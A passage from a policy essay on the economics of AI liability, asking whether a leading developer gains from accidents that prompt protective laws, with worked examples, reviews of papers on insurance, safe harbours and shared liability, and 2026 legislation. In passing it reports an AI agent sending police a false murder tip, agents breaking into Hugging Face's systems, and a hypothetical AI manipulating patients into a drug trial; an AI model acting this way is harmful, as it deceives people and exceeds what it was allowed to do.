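| 2 | 4 | 4 cents | 1.3 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6 | 6 cents | none | 6 cents |

A firm that loses a rival has less business to steal, which weakens its incentive to spend on safety, but its larger sales strengthen that incentive by more. If a law drove out the third of three firms, the other two would each spend more on safety.

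The argument that a protected leader takes more care depends on safety being a fixed cost. In *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, Daughety and Reinganum (2016) explain that if safety instead costs a set amount per unit, the number of firms doesn't affect how safe each product is. Testing a new AI model before release is mostly a fixed cost. But monitoring users' conversations costs more as use grows, so a protected leader would have no particular reason to do more of it.

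Whether a protected leader takes more care also depends on whether customers can see how safe its product is. A business that buys access to an AI model can't easily check how well the developer isolates its tests, and may learn of a problem only after an accident. Daughety and Reinganum review an economic model by Ganuza, Gomez and Robles in which customers can't observe a monopolist's safety but stop buying for a while after an accident. If they stay away long enough, the firm prefers to be careful.

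The threat of losing customers is weaker if they can't do without the product. A company that has built its software around the leader's model could move to a rival after an accident, but it might have to stay if a licensing law had closed the rivals. In the worked example, suppose lost customers account for $1.5 billion of the leader's own loss of $4 billion, and two-thirds of that business would now stay. The leader's own loss falls to $3 billion, its spending on care falls from $208 million to $179 million, and its accident risk rises from 2.5 to 3.3 percent. But a protected leader may also have more sales to lose. If its own loss rises to $5 billion instead, it spends $230 million on care and its risk falls to 2 percent.

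Harm to outsiders weakens the case for relying on a protected firm. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of petrol leaking from a filling station's underground tank into the local water supply. A stronger tank protects the neighbours but does little for drivers, so they won't pay more for petrol because of it. With fewer firms, each would still spend more on safety. But if safety is cheap relative to the size of the market, and outsiders bear some of the harm without compensation, firms spend too little however many there are. Many of the most serious AI risks, such as attacks on other companies' computers, fall on outsiders.

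The model compares markets with different numbers of firms. It does not include the possibility that an accident leads to a new law, so it is evidence about how much care a leader takes once it has protection, not while it is still hoping for protection.

### Getting strict rules by being safer

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) studies how firms use research to influence regulation. In the model, a regulator announces a pollution standard, and the firms then decide how much to invest in finding cheaper ways to meet it. The regulator sees the results and can revise the standard before the firms compete for customers.

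A firm that finds a cheaper method makes a stricter standard more likely, which would raise its own costs. Puller calls this the "ratchet" effect. It discourages research, but the stricter standard also gives the firm a reason to do research, because it raises the costs of rivals that lack the method.

A monopolist has no rivals to burden, so only the ratchet effect applies. In Puller's numerical example, a regulator that can commit to a standard in advance requires the monopolist to cut pollution per unit by 90 percent, and the monopolist invests in research to do so more cheaply. If the regulator can't commit, the monopolist does no research and the regulator requires only a 77 percent cut. With two competing firms, both do research even without a commitment, and the regulator requires a 97 percent cut.

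This partly answers the first objection. If a licensing law left the leader as the only firm in its market, the leader might sell more and so gain more from safety research. But it would also know that any success in that research could lead officials to demand more of the firm.

The incentive to burden rivals is also sensitive to technology leaks and to the rival's costs. In Puller's example, research falls by a quarter if a fifth of each firm's new technology leaks to the other, and stops if four-fifths leaks. When the rival's costs are only slightly higher than the leader's, the leader gains almost nothing from extra research because the regulator relaxes the standard to keep both firms competing. When they are roughly two and a half to three times as high, the leader invests heavily and the regulator sets a standard so strict that the rival leaves. When they are higher still, the regulator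 sets no standard.

Puller's real cases include DuPont, which supported an international agreement to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals and invested more than $400 million in replacements, while its smaller competitors were far behind in developing their own. The oil company Unocal showed California's regulators in 1991 that cleaner petrol was affordable. The state adopted standards that overlapped with Unocal's pending patents, and courts later let the company collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed them.

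The Unocal case shows that a firm can profit from rules its own research helped bring about. Both cases are weaker evidence about the firms' motives, because Puller relies largely on competitors, officials and outside analysts for them. Puller also cites claims that American carmakers did the opposite in the 1970s by holding back research to delay emission standards.

A firm that can meet a strict standard cheaply is not necessarily careful in everything else. A developer might build an excellent public test for dangerous biological knowledge but monitor its own training runs poorly. Legislators would see the test but probably wouldn't learn about the poor monitoring until something went wrong.

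### Comparing an accident with a safety lead

In the worked example, the licensing law is worth $4 billion to the leader. An accident raises the law's chance of passing from 10 to 60 percent, but costs the leader more than that increase is worth. Suppose the leader could instead spend $300 million on research that gave it a convincing safety lead and raised the law's chance of passing without an accident to 20 percent. The extra ten points would be worth nearly $400 million, which is more than the research would cost.

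The safety lead would also make the leader more careful. An accident would now raise the chance of the law passing by only 40 percentage points, so the leader would spend $157 million instead of $139 million on preventing an accident.

The effect is larger if legislators would no longer copy the leader's procedures after its own accident. Suppose a law passed after such an accident would be worth only $1 billion to the leader. Without an accident, the leader has a 20 percent chance of a law worth $4 billion, so it expects $800 million. After an accident, it has a 60 percent chance of a law worth $1 billion, so it expects $600 million. The accident costs the leader $200 million in expected protection on top of the original $4 billion loss, so it spends $213 million on care. That is slightly more than it would spend if no law were possible, and premise four is false for this leader.

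A safety lead is profitable if officials will act on evidence before a disaster, rivals can't quickly copy the leader's methods, and the resulting rule is worth more to the leader than the research cost. The prospect of gaining from an accident weakens the leader's care most if officials act only when the public is alarmed and the rule favours firms that can afford lawyers and compliance staff, however safe their products are. Congress passed no AI safety law in the autumn of 2026, despite Anthropic's requests for strict testing and a run of incidents, so a developer had little reason to count on either requests or incidents to produce one.

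### Two models of AI companies

Neither of the two game-theoretic models of AI safety mentioned earlier includes a law passed after an accident, but both are relevant to what happens once rules are in force.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a regulator that sets minimum safety levels for the developer of a general-purpose model, for a specialist that adapts it to a field such as medicine or law, or for both. The developer then invests in safety and performance, the specialist invests further in both, and the two share the revenue.

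In the paper's simplest example, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 units of safety when there are no rules, so the finished product reaches 0.5. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which is less than it already reaches, the developer stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist must meet the requirement even without its help. The specialist does only the minimum, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

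Minimum safety levels for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist's product must reach 1, the product is twice as safe as it would be without rules, and both companies earn more. Each company wanted the other to invest more but couldn't rely on a promise to do so, and the rules require that investment.

This model treats safety as a quality that raises revenue, and no accidents occur in it. It also has only one developer, so there is no entrenchment. Still, the result suggests that if legislators respond to an accident by putting the burden on hospitals and law firms that use AI, the developer could become less careful both before and after the law passes.

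Tsoy's model also has a single developer, but it supplies several competing businesses. The developer chooses its safety investment first. The businesses then negotiate their fees, decide how much extra safety work to do themselves, and finally choose how much to produce. Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because each tries to gain sales at the others' expense. The developer may still invest too little.

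Tsoy finds no backfiring effect and attributes the difference to the other paper's assumptions, which include a simpler cost curve and no competition between specialists. Very strict rules could still make the developer leave the market.

Tsoy's model treats accidents only as a routine expense that grows with use. According to an appendix, competing developers and potential newcomers would reduce the developer's fees without changing its safety investment. This implies that a law protecting the developer would make it richer without changing how careful it is. That conclusion seems to depend on the developer serving just as many businesses either way. In the main model, the developer invests more in safety when it serves more businesses, because one round of safety training benefits them all. If competitors took half of its customers, it would probably invest less, as Daughety and Reinganum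 would predict.

### Before and after the law

A leader might therefore be less careful while it hopes for a law and more careful once it has one. Whether this raises or lowers total risk depends on how long each period lasts and how likely the law is to pass.

Suppose the leader in the worked example makes one release while legislators are considering the licensing law, and they then either pass it or drop it for good. The hope of a $4 billion gain raises the accident risk of that first release from 2.5 to 5 percent. If the law fails, that gain is no longer possible, and the risk of each later release returns to 2.5 percent. If it passes, the later risk depends on how the law affects the leader.

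The law's overall chance of passing is 12.5 percent, which is the original 10 percent plus 2.5 points from the 5 percent chance of an accident that adds 50 points. The last column of the table shows how many later releases it takes for the expected improvement to make up for the extra risk of the first release.

| Effect of the law on the leader | Risk of each later release if the law passes | Later releases needed |
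|---|---|---|
| Customers can't leave, so its own loss falls to $3 billion | 3.3% | Never makes up for it |
| Its own loss stays at $4 billion | 2.5% | Never makes up for it |
| It has more sales to lose, so its own loss rises to $5 billion | 2% | 40 |
| The law requires it to spend $300 million on care | 1% | 14 |

If larger sales make the leader more careful, each later release is half a percentage point safer, but only if the law passes. The law has a one in eight chance of passing, so the average improvement is a sixteenth of a point per release. At two major releases a year, it would take twenty years to make up for the added risk of the first release, or seven years if the law directly required more care.

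A law that was more likely to pass even without an accident would do better. If its chance of passing were 40 percent without an accident and 90 percent after one, the leader would be just as careless at first, but the required $300 million of care would make up for that carelessness after four releases.

These figures leave out the smaller rival. The prospect of the law makes the rival more careful at first, and if the law then forces it to close, its accidents stop. Counting both firms, and assuming that larger sales make the leader more careful, the break-even point comes after five releases instead of 40. If the leader's accidents did 50% more harm because it now served the rival's customers, breaking even would take eight releases. A law that closed only small start-ups with low-risk products would bring much less of this benefit.

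## Liability that removes the gain

In the worked example, an accident does $10 billion of harm but costs the leader only $2 billion on balance, so the leader takes too little care. Courts could correct this by making the leader pay more.

### How much the leader would have to pay

The leader takes the ideal amount of care when its net loss from an accident, L − qG, equals the harm, H, so that

L = H + qG

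The firm's own loss must therefore equal the harm plus the gain it expects from new rules. In the example, the leader's loss would have to rise from $4 billion to $12 billion. Of the extra $8 billion, $6 billion covers harm that now falls on other people and $2 billion cancels the expected gain.

| What the leader pays for | Own loss | Net loss | Spending on care | Accident probability | Care plus expected harm |
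|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its present share of the harm | $4 billion | $2 billion | $139 million | 5% | $639 million |
| Its present share plus the expected gain | $6 billion | $4 billion | $208 million | 2.5% | $458 million |
| The whole harm | $10 billion | $8 billion | $277 million | 1.25% | $402 million |
| The whole harm plus the expected gain | $12 billion | $10 billion | $300 million | 1% | $400 million |

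Adding the leader's $2 billion regulatory gain to its liability makes little difference. If a court charged the leader for the whole harm but ignored that gain, society would be only about $3 million per release worse off than in the ideal case.

The gain matters more for accidents that frighten legislators but do modest harm. Suppose the leak of private conversations described earlier did $1.5 billion of harm, and the leader had to pay for all of it. The leader would still expect to gain $1.2 billion from new rules, so its net loss would be $300 million. On the same curve, that loss would be too small to make the leader spend anything on prevention.

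Victims also don't always win their lawsuits. If they collected only half the time, the added award would have to be $16 billion to cost the leader $8 billion on average. Part of that award would be punitive, because $16 billion is more than the accident's whole harm.

Strictly, the right amount also depends on the new law and on the firm. If the law made society $4 billion better off, the leader's loss should be only $10 billion. The smaller rival expects to lose $1 billion from the law, so its loss should be $9 billion. No court is likely to charge a firm less because it expects the law to hurt it, but the error from charging both firms $10 billion would be small.

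### Measuring the gain or taking it back

A court would have to estimate two things to add qG to an award: what the leader would have earned without the law, and how likely the law was without the accident. Courts already estimate lost profits in business disputes, but for the second estimate they would have to guess what a legislature would have done.

Delay makes the firm's gain a little easier to estimate. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years, or even decades, can pass between a claim and a final judgment. By then a court would know whether the law had passed and how the market had changed. But most claims settle before judgment, and settlements rarely produce a careful estimate of the gain.

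A court could instead wait to see whether the law passes and, if it does, take part of the leader's extra profit. It shouldn't take all of it, because the law might have passed without the accident. In the example, the accident raised the law's chance of passing from 10 to 60 percent, so it accounts for five-sixths of the 60 percent. Taking five-sixths of the $4 billion, or about $3.3 billion, whenever the law passes would cost the leader $2 billion on average, which equals its expected gain from the accident.

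If the accident had raised the chance only from 90 to 95 percent, the right share would be one-nineteenth, or about $210 million. A court that took the full $4 billion would charge the leader nineteen times the right amount.

Removing the leader's gain would also be legally difficult. Courts can make wrongdoers give up the profits of a wrong, but here the profit comes from a law passed after the accident, and the leader could reply that it earned the money by obeying a valid law. Making it surrender the profits would therefore probably require separate legislation, which the leader would have every reason to oppose. Full compensation alone comes so close to the ideal in the main example that it looks like the better use of political effort.

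### Firms that cannot pay and harms that nobody can trace

Liability removes the gain only if the firm can pay the damages. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) models firms that can escape damages through bankruptcy. In the model, a firm takes the right amount of care if it is worth more than the damages from the largest possible accident, and too little if it is worth less.

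Van ’t Veld and colleagues argue that a poor firm's owners do better to pay themselves dividends before anything goes wrong than to spend the money on safety. They were replying to some economists who had argued that a poor firm might be just as careful, because the money it spends on safety would otherwise be lost in a bankruptcy.

Firms also rearrange themselves to have less to lose. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills in American waters. Shell and Elf announced that they would ship less oil there in their own vessels, and a Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil until it arrived, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of tankers in the American trade in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991, though some of the increase may have come before the Act. An AI developer could similarly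 limit its losses by putting its riskiest tests in a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts held the parent company responsible.

The expected regulatory gain weakens care most in firms that can comfortably pay for their accidents. Suppose the leader were worth only $5 billion and owed $12 billion after an accident. Its owners would lose the whole $5 billion whether or not the licensing law passed, because any gain would go to the victims. They would spend $230 million on care, less than the ideal $300 million but much more than the $139 million they would spend if they expected the firm to survive and profit.

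The biggest AI developers could probably pay for a very large accident. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could pay that much, and many start-ups could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which was then valued at $300 billion. Investors were discussing a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026, so OpenAI could probably raise the money now. Trout once thought the industry's main problem was judgment-proofness, meaning that companies can't pay the damages they owe, but now doubts that OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if each had to keep $20 billion in cash.

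No company could pay for the worst AI accidents. For scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) notes that Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit damages well below such sums because they think enormous liability is unfair.

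Liability is also hard to prove. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Several companies may also have played a part, such as the developer, a business that adapted the model, and the customer who ran it, and each can blame the others. A leading firm with a one in ten chance of having to pay is in much the same position as one that owes a tenth of the damages.

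Negligence law further limits what courts consider. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a car crash, where courts ask whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be so big. With AI, they would probably ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Weil would apply strict liability to advanced AI, as courts do to blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* after the Hugging Face break-in.

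### Punitive damages for near misses

Since nobody can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, Weil proposes charging developers for the risk beforehand. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the developer would pay for both that harm and the uninsurable risk it had run. Weil imagines an AI system that manipulates patients into joining a drug trial, where some suffer serious side effects. The harm is limited, but a system that deceives people like this might do far worse elsewhere.

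The award depends on how common near misses are. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, the award for each should be a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost. If a firm could pay at most $20 billion each time, as Trout estimates, this would cover a catastrophe costing $20 trillion, which is more than the pandemic cost. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to $200 billion. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI models in advance, as they do medicines.

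This proposal would do more than any other to remove the regulatory gain. The leader has the least reason to prevent near misses like the leaked conversations. A punitive award of $5 billion would turn the leader's expected profit of $200 million from the original leak into a loss of $4.8 billion.

However, such liability would also punish firms for finding out what their systems had done. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's agents sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic seems to have discovered this only months later, while searching old logs. A company that could owe billions of dollars in damages over such a discovery might stop searching. To prevent this, the penalty for concealing a near miss would have to exceed those damages, and someone outside the company would need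 a fair chance of catching the concealment.

The proposal also depends on a victim suing for damages. In September 2026, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, asking for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. The group did not ask for money, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI called the suit meritless.

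### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money to pay for the damage, the other leading developers would cover the rest. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. The aim is to compensate victims and to give the firms a reason to watch each other.

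In the worked example, the leader expects to gain $2 billion from a rival's accident. Suppose the rival could pay only $3 billion of the $10 billion in damages, and the leader owed 40 percent of the rest. The leader would then owe $2.8 billion, which is $800 million more than its expected gain. Cutting the rival's accident risk by one percentage point would save the leader $8 million instead of costing it $20 million, so the leader would have a reason to share its testing methods. If the rival could pay the full damages itself, the leader would owe nothing and would still profit from the accident.

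Friedman worries that firms would take less care if others had to pay for their mistakes. The simplest answer is to make the responsible firm spend everything it has before others pay. But Friedman is open to a lower threshold, since a firm on the verge of a safety breakthrough might be worth saving.

A lower threshold would be dangerous if the leader had the accident. Suppose it caused $50 billion of damage, paid the first $20 billion, and left the rest to its competitors. A start-up with a 1 percent share would owe $300 million, perhaps many times its annual revenue. The leader would survive, but the accident would put some of its rivals out of business even before legislators passed any new rules. Making the leader exhaust its assets first would prevent this, because its owners would have nothing left with which to profit from the reduced competition. Exempting firms below a certain size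 would also protect start-ups.

Congress created a similar scheme for nuclear power in 1975, when it made every American reactor operator contribute to damages from a large accident at any plant, with payments due only after the accident. Trout points out that the operators set up their inspection body and mutual insurer only after Three Mile Island. The threat of a future bill apparently wasn't enough to make them police each other. Annual premiums may have worked better, although the shock of the accident could also explain the change.

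### Compulsory insurance

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, argues that insurance makes accidents less likely only if the insurer's inspections, conditions for cover and safety research outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages.

Ordinary insurance policies exclude many of the worst AI risks, including failures of critical infrastructure. Trout would therefore require the few most advanced developers to insure against named catastrophes for at least $2 billion each. Commercial insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent, but would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

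Trout expects a mutual to work best because its members know the technology and would pay for each other's accidents. A mutual might also weaken the effect of the leader's expected gain. The smaller rival expects to lose $1 billion if the leader has an accident, and as a member it could insist that the leader take more care.

An insurance requirement can itself protect the leader, depending on its details. Large companies often own a "captive", an insurer that covers only its parent. If the law accepted captives, Google could insure itself cheaply, while a start-up that needed $300 million of cover at 8 percent would pay $24 million a year. Mattel gained a similar advantage when regulators let it test toys in its own laboratories. Trout would ban captives, both for this reason and because they have little independence from their parents, and suggests that smaller developers might need less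 cover. A mutual could also keep competitors out if developers had to join it to operate and its largest members controlled admission.

Insurers have a mixed record with new risks. They handled some large cyberattacks well. The NotPetya attack of 2017 led to about $3 billion in claims, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about a third of that year's premiums. But insurers did badly with risks they had not anticipated, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. AI catastrophes may include both kinds of risk.

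An insurer's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under strict liability, it saves money whenever it prevents an accident. Trout warns that under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry might prefer to keep standards low, because courts often judge a firm's care by what other firms do. That is a good reason to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability.

### Safe harbours

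A safe harbour protects a firm from lawsuits if it has followed certain rules. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) makes the economic case for it.

In one model, some firms are safe whatever they do, while others need an extra precaution to be safe. Courts sometimes mistake a safe firm for an unsafe one, so a firm that did nothing wrong may have to pay damages after an accident. Some safe firms stay out of the market to avoid that risk. Society loses as a result, because firms in the model receive less than the full benefit of what they produce, as when a drug is worth far more to patients than its maker earns. A regulator can help by examining firms in advance and promising that those it judges safe will owe lower damages.

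Full immunity for firms that comply with regulation is best only if the activity is worth having even from firms that skip the precaution. If it isn't, a firm that complies should still face some damages, because the regulator will have approved some unsafe firms by mistake. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that some vaccines might justify full immunity, but aircraft maintenance would not. They conclude that full immunity "should be quite rare".

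In the worked example, releasing a model with no spending on care causes $2 billion of expected harm. By this test, full immunity would make sense only if the release were worth more than $2 billion to society. A popular AI model might be worth that much, unless it could also cause a catastrophe costing trillions.

Their model leaves out competition between firms and new laws prompted by accidents. Including them makes a safe harbour look riskier. Suppose the licensing law in the example also gave immunity to any developer that followed procedures the leader already used, and that damages made up $2.5 billion of the leader's $4 billion loss from an accident. After the law passed, an accident would cost the leader only $1.5 billion. Its combined spending on care and expected accident losses would fall from $308 million to $210 million per release, saving nearly $1 billion over ten releases.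 The law would be worth about $5 billion to the leader instead of $4 billion.

The leader would take less care both before and after the law passed. While it hoped for the law, it would cut its spending from $139 million to about $110 million per release, and the accident risk would be almost 7 percent. Once it had immunity, it would have no reason to spend more than the law required. A demanding standard would prevent this second problem, and if the law required $300 million of care, immunity would do little harm. Rivals that could not meet the standard would still face lawsuits, which would give the leader a further advantage.

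A negligence rule can work like a safe harbour. According to Weil, Anthropic told California legislators in 2024 that a developer should be liable for a catastrophe if its safety procedures fell short of best practices. In a young field, the leading firms largely decide what those practices are. That may be sensible, since they know most about the technology, but it makes a leading firm's own habits the test of whether it was careless.

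American law generally gives firms less protection than a safe harbour would. Courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, and van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislators to be cautious about changing this. The Supreme Court has treated similar products differently. In 2008 it held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits over the device's safety, but in 2009 it held that approval of a drug's label does not block such lawsuits.

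### The law in December 2026

Europe is about to make it easier to sue AI developers. The European Union has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. From 9 December 2026, the revised rules treat software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defect even if they were not at fault, and a faulty or missing security update can count as a defect, as can any other faulty update. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not put the bill needed to adopt the rules before parliament.

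The new directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either too hard to prove. But only individuals can claim, and mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must pay if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money.

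The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company and its losses came from a research model that OpenAI never put on the market. Still, the directive raises developers' own losses from a new accident without creating any regulatory gain, because the EU adopted it before the incidents of 2026.

The EU also dropped the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to prove that a careless AI company had caused a victim's harm. Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about bringing it back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one Green member wants a law that also covers testing and development, while centre-right members think the AI Act is enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also lists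 harm during testing as an open question.

The United States has no federal law on liability for AI. Companies still face ordinary negligence claims, but *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous systems unsettled. Several proposals would change that.

| Proposal | Effect on liability |
|---|---|
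| Hawley and Murphy's Senate bill | Makes developers and operators of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act in the House | Makes it easier for outsiders to sue developers |
| Senate draft with a duty of care | Lets the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm |
| Lummis's RISE Act (2025) | Protects developers from some lawsuits when professionals use their products, if the developers disclose enough about them |

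*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the first of these, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the second. The third is the Senate bill that has since stalled. Senators were still debating the commerce secretary's power in mid-September, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Hawley's position is "if you break it, you pay for it", which puts him at odds with much of the Republican party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

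Since January 2026, California has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. By contrast, an earlier state bill, SB 813, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in court.

Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The law's terms would determine whether it helped or hurt OpenAI. A cap on damages or a safe harbour could make it valuable to a leading firm. Strict liability without these protections might also help the leading firm if it discouraged open-weight models, as Kahn warns it could. But van ’t Veld and colleagues find that liability can favour small firms, because they can escape large claims through bankruptcy.

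A strict liability law without such protections could make the leader more careful even before it passed. Suppose the leader in the example expected an accident to raise this law's chance of passing, rather than a licensing law's, by the same 50 percentage points. Paying for the full harm would cost the leader about $92 million more per release, or roughly $900 million over ten releases. G would be negative, and the leader would spend $219 million on preventing the accident instead of $139 million.

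## Rules that do not reward an accident

Damages raise the leader's own loss, L. Legislators can also reduce the leader's expected gain from new rules, qG, which is $2 billion in the worked example. They can lower q by making the passage of rules depend less on accidents, or lower G by writing rules that are worth less to the leader.

### Settling the rules before an accident

If Congress passed the licensing law now, q would be zero, and the leader would spend $208 million on care instead of $139 million. Spending would also rise, to $197 million, if the law had a 50 percent chance of passing without an accident and still had a 60 percent chance after one.

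Legislators who aren't ready to regulate could instead decide in advance what an accident will trigger, but a poor choice would make the incentive problem worse. If licensing for the whole industry began automatically after the first serious accident, and never otherwise, q would be 100 percent. The $4 billion gain would cancel the leader's entire loss, so the leader would have no financial reason to prevent the accident. A safer design ties industry-wide rules to a date or a test result, and has an accident trigger penalties only for the firm responsible.

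Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that relies on test results. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. They object that most of the harm AI already does falls far below that level.

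Acting early means acting with less knowledge. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) cites the "Collingridge dilemma", in which governments know little about a technology's risks until it is entrenched, and by then it is hard to control. For example, the reporting rules that California and New York had already adopted did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

In the worked example, settling the law early makes the leader more careful, which saves society $181 million per release. It also makes the smaller rival slightly less careful, because an accident can no longer lead to a law that hurts it, and this costs society $28 million per release. Over ten releases by each firm, the net saving is about $1.5 billion. The early law would not be worth it if, because it was written with less knowledge, it did $1.5 billion more damage than a later one.

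An agency that could update the standards would reduce this drawback. But if it tightened them mainly after accidents, a leading firm that expected to benefit from tighter standards would again have something to gain from an accident. Updating the standards on a fixed timetable would weaken that incentive, although an accident shortly before an update would still influence the new standards.

### Making the rules worth less to the leader

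If an accident might still lead to a law, legislators can make that law worth less to the leading firm. Reducing this value, G, from $4 billion to $1 billion would raise the firm's spending on care to $195 million.

One way to keep rules from rewarding an accident is to spare small developers costs they can't bear, as the American state laws do with their revenue thresholds. However, a small developer can also cause great harm. On the worked example's curve, a judgment-proof start-up worth $50 million would spend nothing on care and run a 20 percent risk of a $10 billion accident. Exempting it from testing could remove its only reason to take care.

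It is better to base the testing requirement on a system's danger and the payment on the firm's size. The danger depends partly on how people use the system. Kalkar and colleagues note that one model might both screen job applicants and draft emails, and that only the screening might need an outside evaluation.

Public funding would keep the cost of testing from driving out small firms. To spare taxpayers, Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies instead pay into a common fund on a sliding scale. Drug companies have similarly paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. If 30 developers each needed $5 million of testing a year and the industry earned $150 billion, a levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would cover the total. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay $20,000, and a leading firm with $50 billion would pay $50 million.

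Legislators should also avoid exempting products already on sale, since newcomers have none. A single deadline for old and new models would treat all firms alike, but it might force businesses to stop using a model they depend on. A transition period would help those businesses but leave untested models on sale for longer. It would be fair only if newcomers could sell untested models during that period too.

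A review date limits how long any protection lasts. If the leader's $4 billion gain arrived evenly over ten years and the law expired after three, G would be $1.2 billion and the leader would spend $192 million on care. If the leader thought Congress had an even chance of renewing the law for the other seven years, G would be $2.6 billion and spending on care would fall to $169 million. Useful safety rules could also expire if Congress were deadlocked, so it may be wiser to put an expiry date only on the clauses that restrict entry.

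Competition authorities could examine a safety bill before the vote, estimate which firms it would force to close, and look for a version that prevented the same harm with fewer closures. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) goes further and proposes a new agency responsible for both safety testing and competition. Either arrangement could delay urgent rules. Giving the competition authority a deadline and only an advisory role would limit the delay.

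### Penalties for the firm at fault

Officials can also limit their response to the firm that had the accident, by ordering an audit, restricting its new releases or suspending its products. Britain's financial regulator can already make a firm pay for an independent expert review of its activities, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest similar reviews for AI. If a halt to new releases cost the leader $500 million a month, a four-month halt after every accident would cancel its $2 billion expected gain. Its rivals could use that time to catch up.

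The US government has already restricted individual developers. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. A leading firm that expects to negotiate its way out of a penalty won't fear it much, so the law should define in advance what a firm must do before a suspension ends.

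In Bova and colleagues' model, a developer caught being unsafe has to slow to half the speed of a safe one. Banning the developer completely would be a stronger deterrent, which matters most when regulators catch few offenders. But Bova and colleagues doubt that a government could keep a powerful company out of a market where it is well established, and would reserve shutdowns for truly reckless conduct. Stopping new releases also harms customers less than withdrawing a product they already use.

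Like heavy damages, severe penalties give firms a reason to hide incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that databases of AI incidents rely on media coverage and so miss unreported ones. Suppose the leader faces a $2 billion penalty and has a one in four chance of being caught if it stays silent. Silence then costs it $500 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, the law would have to add a penalty of more than $6 billion for concealment.

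The law could instead reduce the penalty for firms that report promptly. If the reduced penalty were below $500 million, reporting would be cheaper than silence even with no extra penalty for concealment. But if the leader expected to pay only $500 million after a serious accident, it would spend $161 million on care instead of $208 million. Lower penalties therefore suit near misses and small incidents, which are easy to hide, rather than accidents a company can't hide, such as a worm that has infected millions of machines.

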